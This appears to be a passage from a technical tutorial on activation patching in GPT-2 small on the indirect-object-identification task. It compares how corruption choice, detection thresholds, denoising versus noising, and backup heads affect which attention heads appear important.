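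On swapped prompts, Δ*v* is exactly zero at positions 0 to 9. The value patch can therefore affect a head only as far as it attends to S2 or later. For the shops sentence this predicts which patch should work for each group:

| Heads | Attend from | To, in the clean run | To, in the corrupted run | Values there | Effective patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | S2 | "John", position 2 | "Mary", position 4 | Same in both runs | Pattern |
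| 5.5, 6.9 | S2 | "and", position 3 | "went", position 5 | Same in both runs | Pattern |
| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2, position 10 | S2, position 10 | Different | Values |
| 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | END | "Mary", position 4 | "John", position 2 | Same in both runs | Pattern |

This division appears in the TransformerLens notebook. The heatmap of value patches is hard to interpret on its own, but the middle heads separate from the rest in a scatter plot of value patches against output patches. In the notebook, a head's value score and pattern score also add up to roughly its output score. This is probably because the third sum in the equation is small, since either the weights or the relevant values stay about the same in every row of the table.

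In head 9.9, the value vector at position 4 carries the name "Mary" to END. Patching the values has no effect because both runs already have the same vector there. The result shows which part of the head responds to a change in S2, not whether the values matter.

The pattern comes from queries and keys, which the library can also patch. One function patches the outputs, queries, keys, values and patterns of every head in 720 passes. The keys at positions 0 to 9 are the same in both runs, so when an early or late head moves its attention from one name to the other, its query must be the cause. For the name movers, this agrees with Wang and colleagues, who traced the influence of the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries.

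The finest grid available has a cell for every combination of head, destination position and source position, 32,400 in all. Patching a single cell replaces one attention weight and leaves the others alone, so the weights no longer add up to 1. The repeated name first appears at position 2 in half of the notebook's eight prompts and at position 4 in the other half, so averaging over the batch mixes attention to S1 with attention to IO.

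### Components without connections

Together, the grids show which heads matter, where they act, and whether the change lies in what they copy or where they attend, but not which head reads from which. For example, heads 3.0, 5.5 and 8.6 all have sizeable scores. They could score highly whether 3.0 and 5.5 each pass information directly to 8.6, or 3.0 passes it to 5.5, which passes it to 8.6. Wang and colleagues found the first arrangement, in which duplicate token heads and induction heads feed the S-inhibition heads separately.

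The architecture rules out some connections, since a head can influence only later layers, and it can influence a later position only if some head attends back from there. Attention patterns narrow the choice further. The remaining ambiguity is the kind Heimersheim and Nanda describe with three components. Component A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the result, as head 10.7 does with head 9.9. An ordinary patch to A changes everything downstream, so the two cases look the same. Path patching is the next step for telling them apart.

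## How the corrupted prompt changes which heads stand out

The sweep in the TransformerLens notebook used only one kind of corrupted prompt, with S2 swapped. Repeating it with a different corruption gives a different list of heads, even with the same model, task and metric.

Zhang and Nanda made this comparison on GPT-2 small. They restored one head at a time and averaged its effect over 500 IOI sentences. To avoid judging heatmaps by eye, they applied the same two-standard-deviation rule as in their comparison of metrics.

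They corrupted the sentences in two places:

- **At S2**, they replaced the repeated name with the IO name, which gives the swapped prompt.
- **At S1 and IO**, they replaced both names with random ones and left S2 alone, giving "When Alice and Bob went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The rest of this section calls it the *new-name prompt*.

In both places they also tried adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings instead of changing the names.

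### The heads detected under each corruption

A head is positive if its clean output moves the corrupted run towards the clean answer, and negative if it moves the run further away.

| Corruption | Metric | Positive heads | Negative heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2 swapped | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| S2 swapped | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| S2 swapped | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
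| Noise at S2 | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise at S2 | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise at S2 | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| New names at S1 and IO | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| New names at S1 and IO | Probability | 9.9 | None |
| New names at S1 and IO | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |
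| Noise at S1 and IO | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise at S1 and IO | Probability | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |
| Noise at S1 and IO | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |

When logit difference is the metric, three of the four S-inhibition heads stand out with swapped prompts, but only one of the three name movers does. With new-name prompts, all three name movers stand out and no S-inhibition heads do. Only heads 9.9, 10.7 and 11.10 stand out with both types of prompt.

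Every head in the table belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, but no row comes close to covering the whole circuit. Zhang and Nanda compared their detections at S2 with the circuit's 13 best-understood heads, which exclude the previous token heads, the backup name movers and the "fuzzy" heads. Patching with swapped prompts and logit difference detected seven of the 13. New-name prompts add heads 9.6 and 10.0, and noise at S2 adds head 3.0. The other three, heads 0.1, 6.9 and 7.3, do not appear in any row. Zhang and Nanda conclude that finding the full circuit requires both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

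With logit difference as the metric, the choice of which tokens to corrupt affects which heads stand out much more than the choice of how to corrupt them. Noise and new names give the same five heads when S1 and IO are corrupted, and noise adds only head 3.0 when S2 is corrupted. Moving the corruption from S2 to S1 and IO removes four heads from the list and adds two. Noise distorts the results more with the other two metrics, where head 0.10 appears to hurt performance although it helps on clean prompts.

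The close agreement between noise and real words doesn't hold on every task. Zhang and Nanda also tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 45. They corrupted the 45 by either replacing it with 01 or adding noise, and averaged the results over 300 prompts. With logit difference, five heads stood out under the replacement and eight under noise, but only three stood out under both.

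#### ABC prompts

Zhang and Nanda also patched every head with ABC prompts, but they published only heatmaps for this test, with no list of detected heads. They write in the appendix that no negative head appears in the plot, which seems to contradict their statement in the main text that logit difference still detects both negative name movers with ABC prompts. The appendix remark probably refers only to the probability heatmap, since they call the result expected and refer back to their argument about probability having a minimum of zero.

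#### A gap in KL divergence

KL divergence agreed with logit difference on swapped prompts, but it missed both negative name movers with either corruption of S1 and IO. Probability missed them too, perhaps because the IO name had almost no probability left to lose. That can't explain why KL divergence missed them, because it depends on the logarithm of the probability, which can fall without limit. The table lists heads but not effect sizes, so the two heads may have fallen just short of the threshold. Even so, it is risky to assume that KL divergence can replace logit difference on a new corruption because the two agreed on swapped prompts.

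### Following one sentence through the circuit

Zhang and Nanda suggest that each corruption lets patching trace different information. They find it natural that changing the names brings out the name movers and their negative counterparts, since name movers write the name they attend to. They do not explain in detail why the S-inhibition heads disappear. The following explanation is inferred from the known circuit, and neither paper tests it directly.

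Head 8.6 is an S-inhibition head. In the clean run, its output at END steers the name movers away from position 2 and from the name "John". The output doesn't contain "Mary", so it helps the model predict "Mary" only because hers is the other name in the text.

| | Swapped prompt | New-name prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Names at positions 2, 4 and 10 | John, Mary, Mary | Alice, Bob, John |
| Restoring 8.6 shifts the name movers | From "John" to "Mary" | From "Alice" to "Bob" |
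| Effect on logit(Mary) − logit(John) | Rises | Changes little |
| Restoring 9.9 writes at END | "Mary" | "Mary" |
| Effect on logit(Mary) − logit(John) | Rises | Rises |

On the swapped prompt, restoring head 8.6 moves some of the name movers' attention from position 2 to position 4. The name movers copy the token at position 4, "Mary", so the logit difference rises.

On the new-name prompt, the same patch should cause a similar shift in attention. But position 4 now holds "Bob", so the name movers copy "Bob", and the metric includes only the logits for Mary and John. The patch may therefore shift attention as expected but have almost no effect on the score.

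Wang and colleagues' experiment on the position and token signals supports the claim that the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers whatever the names are. Most of the logit difference remained when the S-inhibition outputs came from sentences with different names, so the name movers must have used the position signal.

Induction head 5.5 acts one step earlier. Its clean output at S2 indicates that the name is a repeat and that it first appeared at position 2. The S-inhibition heads copy this information to END, and the name movers again shift their attention from "Alice" to "Bob".

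Head 9.9 is different because its clean output already contains "Mary". Copying that output into any run raises the logit of "Mary", whichever names are in the text. Heads 9.6 and 10.0 should behave the same way. Copying in the clean outputs of 10.7 and 11.10 lowers that logit under either corruption.

Restoring the S-inhibition heads might still have a small effect on new-name prompts. "John" is still at position 10, and a restored head could reduce attention to that position, which would lower the logit for "John". However, these heads already read "John" from position 10 in the corrupted run, so the patch probably changes the token signal little. Zhang and Nanda's list doesn't include these heads, which also suggests that any effect is small.

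An experimenter could test the explanation without additional runs, because the patched run for each new-name prompt has already produced logits for "Alice" and "Bob". If restoring 8.6 redirects the name movers, logit(Bob) − logit(Alice) should rise even though logit(Mary) − logit(John) barely changes. If neither difference changes, the explanation is wrong.

#### Why swapped prompts miss two name movers

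This reasoning doesn't explain why heads 9.6 and 10.0 are missing from the swapped list. Their clean outputs contain "Mary" in that case too, and 9.6 was among the largest contributors to the answer by direct logit attribution.

Head 10.7 may be part of the reason, since it suppresses names in the text that the name movers promote. On a swapped prompt, "Mary" is at position 4, so head 10.7 cancels some of the gain from restoring 9.6. On a new-name prompt, the gain should remain because "Mary" isn't in the text. To check this, an experimenter could restore 9.6 on swapped prompts while holding 10.7 at its corrupted output. If the score for 9.6 then rose well above its usual value, head 10.7 would account for at least some of the missing effect.

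The detection rule may also contribute, because the same effect can pass the threshold in one sweep and miss it in another.

### The two-standard-deviation rule

The rule compares each head with the other 143:

*a head is detected if |effect − mean effect| > 2 × standard deviation of the 144 effects*

Multiplying every effect by the same number scales both sides of the detection comparison equally, so raw logit differences and recovery scores lead to the same detected heads. For the same reason, the different denominators for swapped and new-name prompts do not affect the lists of detected heads.

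They do depend on the size of the other heads' effects. Suppose a head scores 0.08 in two invented sweeps. In the first, four other heads score 0.10 and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.003 and the standard deviation is 0.018, so the threshold is about 0.04 and the head passes. In the second, the four heads score 0.30 instead, which raises the threshold to about 0.11, so the head fails.

A head missing from a list may therefore have no effect, or it may have a real effect that is small next to the largest ones. The notebook gives some evidence that the second case occurs. It also used swapped prompts and logit difference, but Nanda picked out heads by looking at the plots, and all seven of Zhang and Nanda's heads are among his ten. The other three are 3.0, 6.9 and 7.3. TransformerLens describes 3.0 and 6.9 as mattering a lot, so in the larger experiment they were probably below the threshold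 rather than inactive. (The notebook averages over only eight prompts, so some of the disagreement could also be chance.)

The rule can be very strict. With probability as the metric on swapped prompts, a positive head had to raise the IO name's probability by more than 0.033 (the mean effect plus two standard deviations) to stand out. The average probability before patching was 0.03, so a head that doubled it would not have met the threshold.

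The rule also limits how many heads an experiment can detect. By Chebyshev's inequality, no more than a quarter of any set of numbers can lie more than two standard deviations from their mean, or 36 heads here. If the outlying heads are all on the same side of the mean, the limit falls to a fifth, or 28 heads. For example, if 29 heads each scored 0.1 and the others scored 0, the threshold would be just above 0.1 and the experiment would detect none of them. The rule suits behaviours that depend on a few strong heads, but it could miss every head involved in a behaviour that many heads share equally.

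A threshold of two standard deviations can also detect heads when there is nothing to find. If the 144 effects were random draws from a normal distribution, about 4.6% of them, or six or seven heads, would lie beyond it. Swapped prompts with logit difference gave seven, so the number of detections is no evidence that the method works. Much better evidence is that all seven belong to the 26-head circuit, which would happen only about three times in a million if the heads were chosen at random.

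A new task has no published circuit to compare with, so an experimenter needs other checks. The experimenter can measure how much each head's effect varies between prompts. A head that scores 0.03 on nearly every sentence is probably doing something, even if three heads with larger scores keep it off the list. The experimenter can also publish all 144 scores in order. A large gap between the last detected head and the next one would make the list more convincing than a smooth decline through the threshold.

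### What one heatmap supports

If head 8.6 has a high score in the heatmap for swapped prompts, we can conclude from that heatmap alone that the head's output differs between the clean and swapped prompts, and that later parts of the model use this difference when choosing between the two names.

The student can't conclude from this heatmap that head 8.6 carries the name "Mary". Heads 8.6 and 9.9 both have high scores, but 8.6 steers attention while 9.9 copies the answer. The new-name prompts show that head 9.6 also plays a part in the task, even though its cell is pale here.

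The choice of corruption limits what a result means on other tasks too. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark corrupts multiple-choice questions by changing the option labels from A, B, C and D to 1, 2, 3 and 4. According to *Query Circuits* (2025), the circuits found this way consist mainly of connections for matching labels and contain little of the reasoning that links the question to its answers. A reader who knew only that such a circuit came from multiple-choice questions could easily mistake it for the part of the model that holds the knowledge needed to answer them.

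The result also depends on the sentence template. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and measured how much the circuits overlapped. On a subject-verb agreement task in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections with each other. Wu and colleagues report that circuits also depended on the template in IOI.

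Averaging a head's score over templates can hide how much it varies between them. A head that scores 0.15 on a third of the templates and 0 on the rest averages 0.05, the same as a head that scores 0.05 on all of them. Splitting the heatmap by template would distinguish the two heads, and it needs no new runs if the experimenter kept the scores for each prompt.

Other settings can matter even more in automated searches. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) compared variants of a fast, gradient-based approximation to patching. For a Llama model on IOI, the circuits from two of the variants had an overlap of only 0.071, where 1 would mean identical circuits. By the same measure (the number of components in both lists divided by the number in either), Zhang and Nanda's lists for swapped and new-name prompts have an overlap of 3/9, or 0.33. The two figures aren't directly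 comparable, since the first counts connections and the second counts heads. Still, anyone who reports a list of important components needs to report the corruption and other settings too.

### What a second corruption adds

A second heatmap does more than lengthen the list. The combination of results for each head says something about what its output contains.

| Heads | Swapped prompts | New-name prompts | Likely content of the clean output |
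|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Positive | Below the threshold | Information about which name repeats, but not the answer itself |
| 9.9 | Positive | Positive | The answer |
| 9.6, 10.0 | Below the threshold | Positive | The answer, with a weaker effect on swapped prompts |
| 10.7, 11.10 | Negative | Negative | A signal against the answer |

The contrast between heads 8.6 and 9.9 is the most useful part of this table, because a student could find it with two head sweeps of 144 runs each, without looking at attention patterns. The conclusion is still tentative, because a head below the threshold can have a nonzero score. Comparing the two scores would be better than comparing the two lists.

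Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show why it helps to change one part of the prompt at a time. In it, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt replaces both words, restoring the head's output has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. They suggest adding prompts that replace only one of the words. If only "Nobel" is replaced, restoring the head's output should be enough to bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still there. Similarly, the output of the S-inhibition heads is useful only if the prompt contains "Mary" for the name movers to attend to.

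This predicts the results of two other corruptions. The first replaces John at S2 with a new name, as *Query Circuits* does in its IOI sentences. An example is "When John and Mary went to the shops, Alice gave the bag to". No name repeats, but Mary is still at position 4, so restoring an S-inhibition head should again raise the logit difference. The second, an ABC prompt, removes Mary, so restoring these heads should have little effect, and the name movers should stand out instead.

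The explanation in this section would need revising if the S-inhibition heads also scored highly when patched into ABC prompts. Wang and colleagues used ABC prompts to help find these heads, but they patched in the other direction, copying activations from the ABC prompts into ordinary sentences that still contained "Mary".

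## Denoising and noising

Most of the experiments so far used denoising, which copies clean activations into a corrupted run. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions can give very different results and are not symmetric. This is true in general, but in one of the most common IOI setups, reversing the direction changes only the sign of the score.

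### Sufficient to restore, necessary to maintain

Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The experimenter puts one clean activation into a corrupted run and checks whether the model prefers "Mary" again. Noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The experimenter corrupts one activation in a clean run and checks whether the model still prefers "Mary". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a paper on circuit discovery, uses the same definitions.

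Whether an activation is sufficient or necessary depends on the rest of the run. It is sufficient if patching it into a corrupted run restores the behaviour. On a swapped prompt, the corrupted run already has both names in their original places, so head 8.6 can help restore "Mary" without carrying that name. An activation is necessary if a clean run loses the behaviour without it. A head that normally produces most of the behaviour isn't necessary in this sense if another head makes up for its loss.

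Sufficiency and necessity do not imply each other. For example, two heads that do the same job may each be sufficient without either being necessary, while two heads that must work together are both necessary but neither is sufficient alone.

The two tests also identify different sets of components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a set that passes a denoising test as a cross-section of the circuit. All the relevant information passes through it, but it may leave out earlier and later stages. For example, Zhang and Nanda recovered the full logit difference on swapped prompts by restoring the four S-inhibition heads, although the circuit also needs heads that detect the repetition and heads that copy the answer.

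In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit for "Nobel Peace Prize", denoising only has to restore the connections from "Nobel" to the attention head and from "Peace" to the neuron. An experimenter who noises everything else must also leave the connection from the head to the neuron clean. Noising therefore traces the whole circuit, not just the cross-section that is enough for denoising.

### AND and OR circuits

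Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with three components, A, B and C, of which only C connects to the output. In the table, 1 means a component has its clean value and 0 means it has its corrupted value. The last column is for a component that adds its inputs, with the sum scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| A | B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B | C = average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
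| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts in the top row, where both inputs are 1, and changes one of them to 0. This switches C off in the AND circuit, but in the OR circuit the other input keeps C on. Denoising starts in the bottom row, where both inputs are 0, and changes one of them to 1. This switches C on in the OR circuit but leaves it off in the AND circuit. Patching C itself works for both noising and denoising in either circuit.

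| Circuit | Denoising finds | Noising finds |
|---|---|---|
| AND | C | A, B and C |
| OR | A, B and C | C |
| Sum | A, B and C | A, B and C |

(Heimersheim and Nanda's paragraph on the OR circuit ends by stating that denoising found only one component. Their own argument shows that they mean noising.)

A neural network can build both gates from a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers alone:

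*A AND B = ReLU(A + B − 1)*

*A OR B = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B)*

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) built the OR gate into a one-layer transformer with two heads. They ran three automatic search methods on it, replacing activations with zeros, and none identified both heads.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain how such a search goes wrong. If a greedy search noises A first, the output doesn't change because B still works, so the search discards A and leaves it corrupted. When it then noises B, the output collapses, so it keeps B. The search therefore reports only one of two equally important heads, whichever it tests second. Methods that estimate each effect from a gradient, with everything else left clean, miss both heads.

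Chen and colleagues also proved the general rule in the table above. Noising recovers complete AND gates and sums, while denoising recovers complete OR gates and sums.

#### Gates in the IOI circuit

Chen and colleagues used the rule in reverse, to infer gates from search results. They searched GPT-2 small for the connections that matter on IOI, once by noising and once by denoising. They classified a connection as part of an AND gate if only noising found it, an OR gate if only denoising found it, and an ADDER gate (a sum) if both did. Their corrupted prompts replaced S2 with a third name.

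To check the labels, they removed one or two inputs to the same component and measured how much the output changed. For AND gates, removing two inputs changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one input changed it very little. For sums, removing the second input added substantially to the change.

The gates also matched the known roles of the heads. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, an induction head depended on both duplicate token heads and previous token heads. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The contributions of the three name movers added up at the output.

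This classification is sensitive to cutoffs. If the denoising search keeps fewer connections than the noising search, many sums will look like AND gates only because the denoising search left out their connections. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by making both searches return the same number of connections. An experimenter who compares two heatmaps faces the same risk with any head near the threshold.

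### On balanced swapped prompts, the directions agree

The shops sentence has two versions, one in which John gives the bag and one in which Mary does. In activation patching, we can run the model on the second version with one head's output copied from its run on the first.

This run is denoising if the first sentence is the clean prompt and noising if the second is. The logits are the same in both cases. Only the order of subtraction changes, because the metric is always the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus the logit of the other answer.

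The table uses the logit differences from the TransformerLens notebook and an invented patch that moves the result by 1.42.

| | "John gave" is clean | "Mary gave" is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Denoising | Noising |
| Metric | logit(Mary) − logit(John) | logit(John) − logit(Mary) |
| Clean value | 3.337 | 3.202 |
| Corrupted value | −3.202 | −3.337 |
| Patched value | −1.782 | 1.782 |
| Change from the unpatched run | 1.420 | −1.420 |
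| Gap between clean and corrupted | 6.539 | 6.539 |
| Score | 0.217 | −0.217 |

The notebook contains both members of all four pairs, so every denoising run has a matching noising run. Let *m* be the average patched logit difference over the eight denoising runs. The eight noising runs are the same runs with the sign reversed, so their average is −*m*. Then

*average denoising score = (m + 3.552) / 7.104*

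*average noising score = (−m − 3.552) / 7.104*

*sum of the two = 0*

The average recovery therefore equals the average loss for any head, layer or group of heads. Sweeping the notebook's prompts again in the other direction would produce the same heatmap with the colours reversed.

This also answers part of a question left open by Zhang and Nanda, who tested only denoising and thought a comparison with noising would be interesting. A swapped IOI sentence is an ordinary IOI sentence, so if both name orders are equally common in the sample, denoising and noising must agree on swapped prompts apart from sampling error.

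Published results provide a rough check. Zhang and Nanda restored the four S-inhibition heads and got a score of 1.04. When Wang and colleagues noised the same heads, the score was about −0.95. The two scores should be equal in size, and they differ by less than 0.1, although the experiments used different samples and may not have patched exactly the same activations.

#### When the equality holds

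The dataset must contain both members of each pair or sample them equally often. For a single clean prompt, denoising and noising are different runs and can give different results.

The metric must also change sign when the two names are swapped, which probability does not do. In the example above, the denoising score would be the rise in the probability of "Mary" and the noising score would be the fall in the probability of "John". These can differ because the probabilities of other words can also change.

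Vaidvanathan and colleagues, using swapped name tokens, found a correlation of 0.919 between the two rankings. With a fully balanced set scored by logit difference, the two rankings by size of effect would have been identical, so their setup must have departed from at least one of those conditions.

#### What happens to the gates

In a swapped run, a corrupted head pushes the output just as strongly toward the other name, rather than having no effect. This changes what the gates look like, so the equality only seems to conflict with the AND and OR table, where the results depended on the direction of patching.

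Suppose C favours "Mary" if either A or B points to her, and favours "John" only if both point to him. This is an OR gate for Mary and an AND gate for John. When "Mary" is the answer, denoising A alone flips C to "Mary" and scores 1. When "John" is the answer, denoising A alone leaves C on "Mary" and scores 0. A's average score over the pair is 0.5. An AND gate for Mary and a plain sum both give the same average.

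A balanced swapped set therefore detects the inputs of all three circuits but can't tell the circuits apart. Chen and colleagues' method would classify every connection as a sum, because both searches would return the same list. Scores for individual prompts preserve some of the difference. The input to a gate scores 1 on one prompt and 0 on its partner, while the input to a sum scores 0.5 on both.

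### ABC prompts break the symmetry

An ABC prompt has no single right answer, so it can't serve as the clean prompt. The dataset therefore has no reversed pairs, and the choice between denoising and noising matters.

Noising the four S-inhibition heads leaves John and Mary in the text but replaces the heads' outputs with those from a sentence without a repeated name. The name movers then lose the signal that steers their attention away from the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues replaced the signal from all four heads to the name movers, the name movers' attention to S1 rose and their attention to IO fell.

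The formula for the position and token signals predicts a logit difference of 0 when both are absent, or about 0.3 after correcting for its tendency to underestimate. If the ABC baseline is 0, a fall from 3.55 to 0.3 is a score of about −0.92. This estimate is an extrapolation, because all six datasets used to derive the formula had some position signal.

When denoising, the same four heads should score close to 0, because they steer the name movers towards "Bob", as they do on new-name prompts. These heads can therefore look almost indispensable in one heatmap and irrelevant in the other.

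For the S-inhibition heads, this is an AND gate, because their steering helps only if "Mary" is present for the name movers to attend to. But restoring "Mary" at position 4 would probably raise the score even without the steering, since the name movers would give it some attention and there would be no "John" to compete with it. An experimenter could test for the AND gate by restoring the four heads together with the residual stream at position 4. A joint score well above the sum of the two separate scores would support it.

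Similarly, the previous token heads' record of "John" at position 3 is useful only if "John" appears again at S2. Restoring that record in an ABC run should therefore have little effect, while corrupting it in a clean run can hurt performance.

#### Which heads to expect

The table combines the published results with the reasoning above.

| Prompts | Denoising | Noising |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped | **Measured:** 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 9.9 help; 10.7 and 11.10 hurt | **Inferred from the equality:** the same seven heads. **Measured:** the four S-inhibition heads together reverse the model's choice |
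| ABC | **Measured:** 10.7 and 11.10 hurt. **Inferred:** 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 help; S-inhibition, induction, duplicate token and previous token heads score near 0 | **Measured by path patching:** 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, all four S-inhibition heads, 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9, 2.2 and 4.11 help; 10.7 and 11.10 hurt. **Inferred for ordinary noising:** the same heads, with the name movers much weaker |

Zhang and Nanda made the swapped-prompt measurements for single heads, and Wang and colleagues made those for the group of four. Zhang and Nanda also report that the logit difference still detects the two negative heads with ABC prompts. The long list in the last cell comes from Wang and colleagues, who used path patching, so it can't substitute for the results of an ordinary noising sweep.

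#### How path patching differs

To measure the effect of one head on a chosen receiver, such as the name movers' queries or the final residual stream, Wang and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on the IOI sentence and on its ABC version, and save both sets of activations.
2. Run the IOI sentence again with every attention head frozen at its saved value, except the chosen head, which gets its ABC output. The MLPs recompute as usual.
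3. Save the input that the receiver would get in this run.
4. Run the IOI sentence once more, overwrite only that input, and record the logit difference.

They averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

An ordinary noising patch is simpler because the model recomputes everything after the patched head. Its score measures the head's effect through all routes to the output, while a path patching score measures the effect through one route. For example, head 8.6 could have a larger score under ordinary noising because it may also influence heads other than the three name movers.

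Freezing also keeps the outputs of later heads from changing in response to the patch. When Wang and colleagues patched the direct path from head 9.9 to the logits, no other head could compensate, so they measured the full direct effect of 9.9. They switched to ordinary patching for the experiment on the position and token signals because later name movers and negative heads depend on earlier ones, and freezing would have hidden those interactions.

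### Backup heads hide the name movers

Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over ABC prompts. The logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18. On the notebook's prompts, head 9.9 alone directly adds 2.99 to the logit difference, so the rest of the model must have made up for nearly all of the loss.

Some of the compensation came from the backup name movers, which began to copy the IO name. Some came from the two negative name movers, which became less harmful, and one of them, head 10.7, even began to help. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backup components, but they had no direct evidence.

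Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 70% figure for this kind of compensation, taken from work on another model. To see how this affects a noising score, suppose that a name mover contributes 2.0 to a clean logit difference of 3.5 and that the corrupted baseline is 0.

| | No compensation | 70% compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Made up by other heads | 0 | 1.4 |
| Logit difference after the patch | 1.5 | 2.9 |
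| Noising score | −0.57 | −0.17 |

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the head is still visible, because 30% of a large effect is usually more than the whole effect of most heads. But its rank can change, since a head that adds only 0.8 and has no backup would score −0.23 and appear more important.

Actual compensation on IOI can be stronger than 70%. When Nanda set head 9.9 to zero in the TransformerLens notebook, later heads made up 79% of its direct contribution. For the three name movers together, the 5% figure implies more than 90%. (The sentences and the replacement values differ, so this is only a rough comparison.)

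The problem also occurs in models larger than GPT-2 small. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied two 8-billion-parameter reward models, which score a chatbot's responses. The direct contribution of each component did not predict the effect of patching it, with average rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.03. Nadaf considers redundant pathways a plausible reason.

#### Why neither direction finds the backups

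Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a name mover and its backup as an OR gate. This explains why noising underrates the name movers and why denoising finds them better. Zhang and Nanda detected all three name movers in a denoising sweep with random names at S1 and IO.

The OR comparison does not fit the backup heads. In the OR table, both inputs are on in the clean run, but a backup head is mostly idle in that run and becomes active only after the name movers fail. Its clean output contributes little, so restoring it by denoising or replacing it by noising has little effect. A sweep over single heads will therefore tend to miss the backup heads in either direction.

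Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by knocking out the name movers and then repeating the search. The same procedure works on other tasks. After a sweep, researchers can disable the strongest heads together and run the sweep again. Any head that scores much higher the second time is a candidate backup.

Chen and colleagues' finding that the name movers add up at the output is compatible with these results, even though removing all the terms of a sum should hurt performance. They removed connections rather than whole heads. Cutting the connection from 9.9 to the output still lets later heads receive 9.9's usual output, so their own outputs don't change in response.

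### Negative heads and scores above 1

A recovery score defines full performance as the clean logit difference, which the negative heads have already lowered. Suppose the corrupted baseline is 0 and the heads' contributions add up. If the helpful heads add 5.0 in total and the negative heads subtract 1.5, the clean value is 3.5.

| Activations restored | Logit difference | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
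| All helpful heads and all negative heads | 3.5 | 1.00 |
| All helpful heads, no negative heads | 5.0 | 1.43 |
| 70% of the helpful contribution, no negative heads | 3.5 | 1.00 |

The second row overshoots the clean value, but the third row is more misleading. It omits almost a third of the helpful contribution and all the negative heads, and these two errors happen to cancel, giving a perfect score.

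Wang and colleagues found something similar on IOI. A simpler circuit, with no negative heads, no backup heads and fewer of the early heads, matched the whole model's logit difference about as well as their full circuit did.

Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. They mention KL divergence as one proposed remedy because it penalises deviations in either direction, though it is less specific than the logit difference. Another precaution is to report helpful and harmful heads separately, so readers can see whether a score near 1 depends on leaving out the harmful heads.

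Negative heads also distort noising results. When a patch weakens a name mover, head 10.7 has less to suppress, so the logit difference falls by less than the name mover's own contribution. Backup and negative heads therefore both make the name movers look less important than they are in a noising heatmap.

### Which direction to use

Nanda prefers denoising for exploration. He argues that if patching one activation is enough to change the corrupted answer to the clean one, that is much stronger evidence than finding that the model does worse without that activation. A model can do worse for many reasons, including damage from the patch, but damage is unlikely to make it produce the right name.

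This argument is strongest with ABC prompts. These prompts don't inflate the logit for the wrong name, so damage from the patch can't raise the score by removing that inflation. A large positive score is therefore hard to explain unless the patch has brought in information about the answer.

The argument for noising is that it misses less, because it detects heads that work only in combination, such as the S-inhibition and previous token heads. It also starts from the run in which the model does the task normally. Most automatic searches use noising. Chen and colleagues compared circuits with equal numbers of connections on IOI and two other tasks, and found that circuits from denoising alone reproduced the model's behaviour less well than those from noising alone. This fits the theory, because a circuit can work without one input of an OR gate but needs every input of an AND gate.

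Combining denoising and noising gave circuits about as accurate as noising alone, but more complete. Removing these circuits from the model did more damage, which suggests that fewer of the remaining components could do the same job. The circuits also varied less between random seeds. With one search method and 1,000 connections on IOI, they differed by about 90 fewer connections than circuits found by noising alone. Chen and colleagues concede that the benefit is mostly theoretical so far, because accuracy hardly changed. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a paper on locating mechanisms in models during post-training, also describes the combined approach.

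Software increasingly supports both denoising and noising. Nadaf's library for reward models has a mode for each, which Nadaf describes as measuring necessity and sufficiency. Each pair of prompts contains a better and a worse response. Unlike the names John and Mary, these aren't interchangeable, so the choice of mode affects the result.

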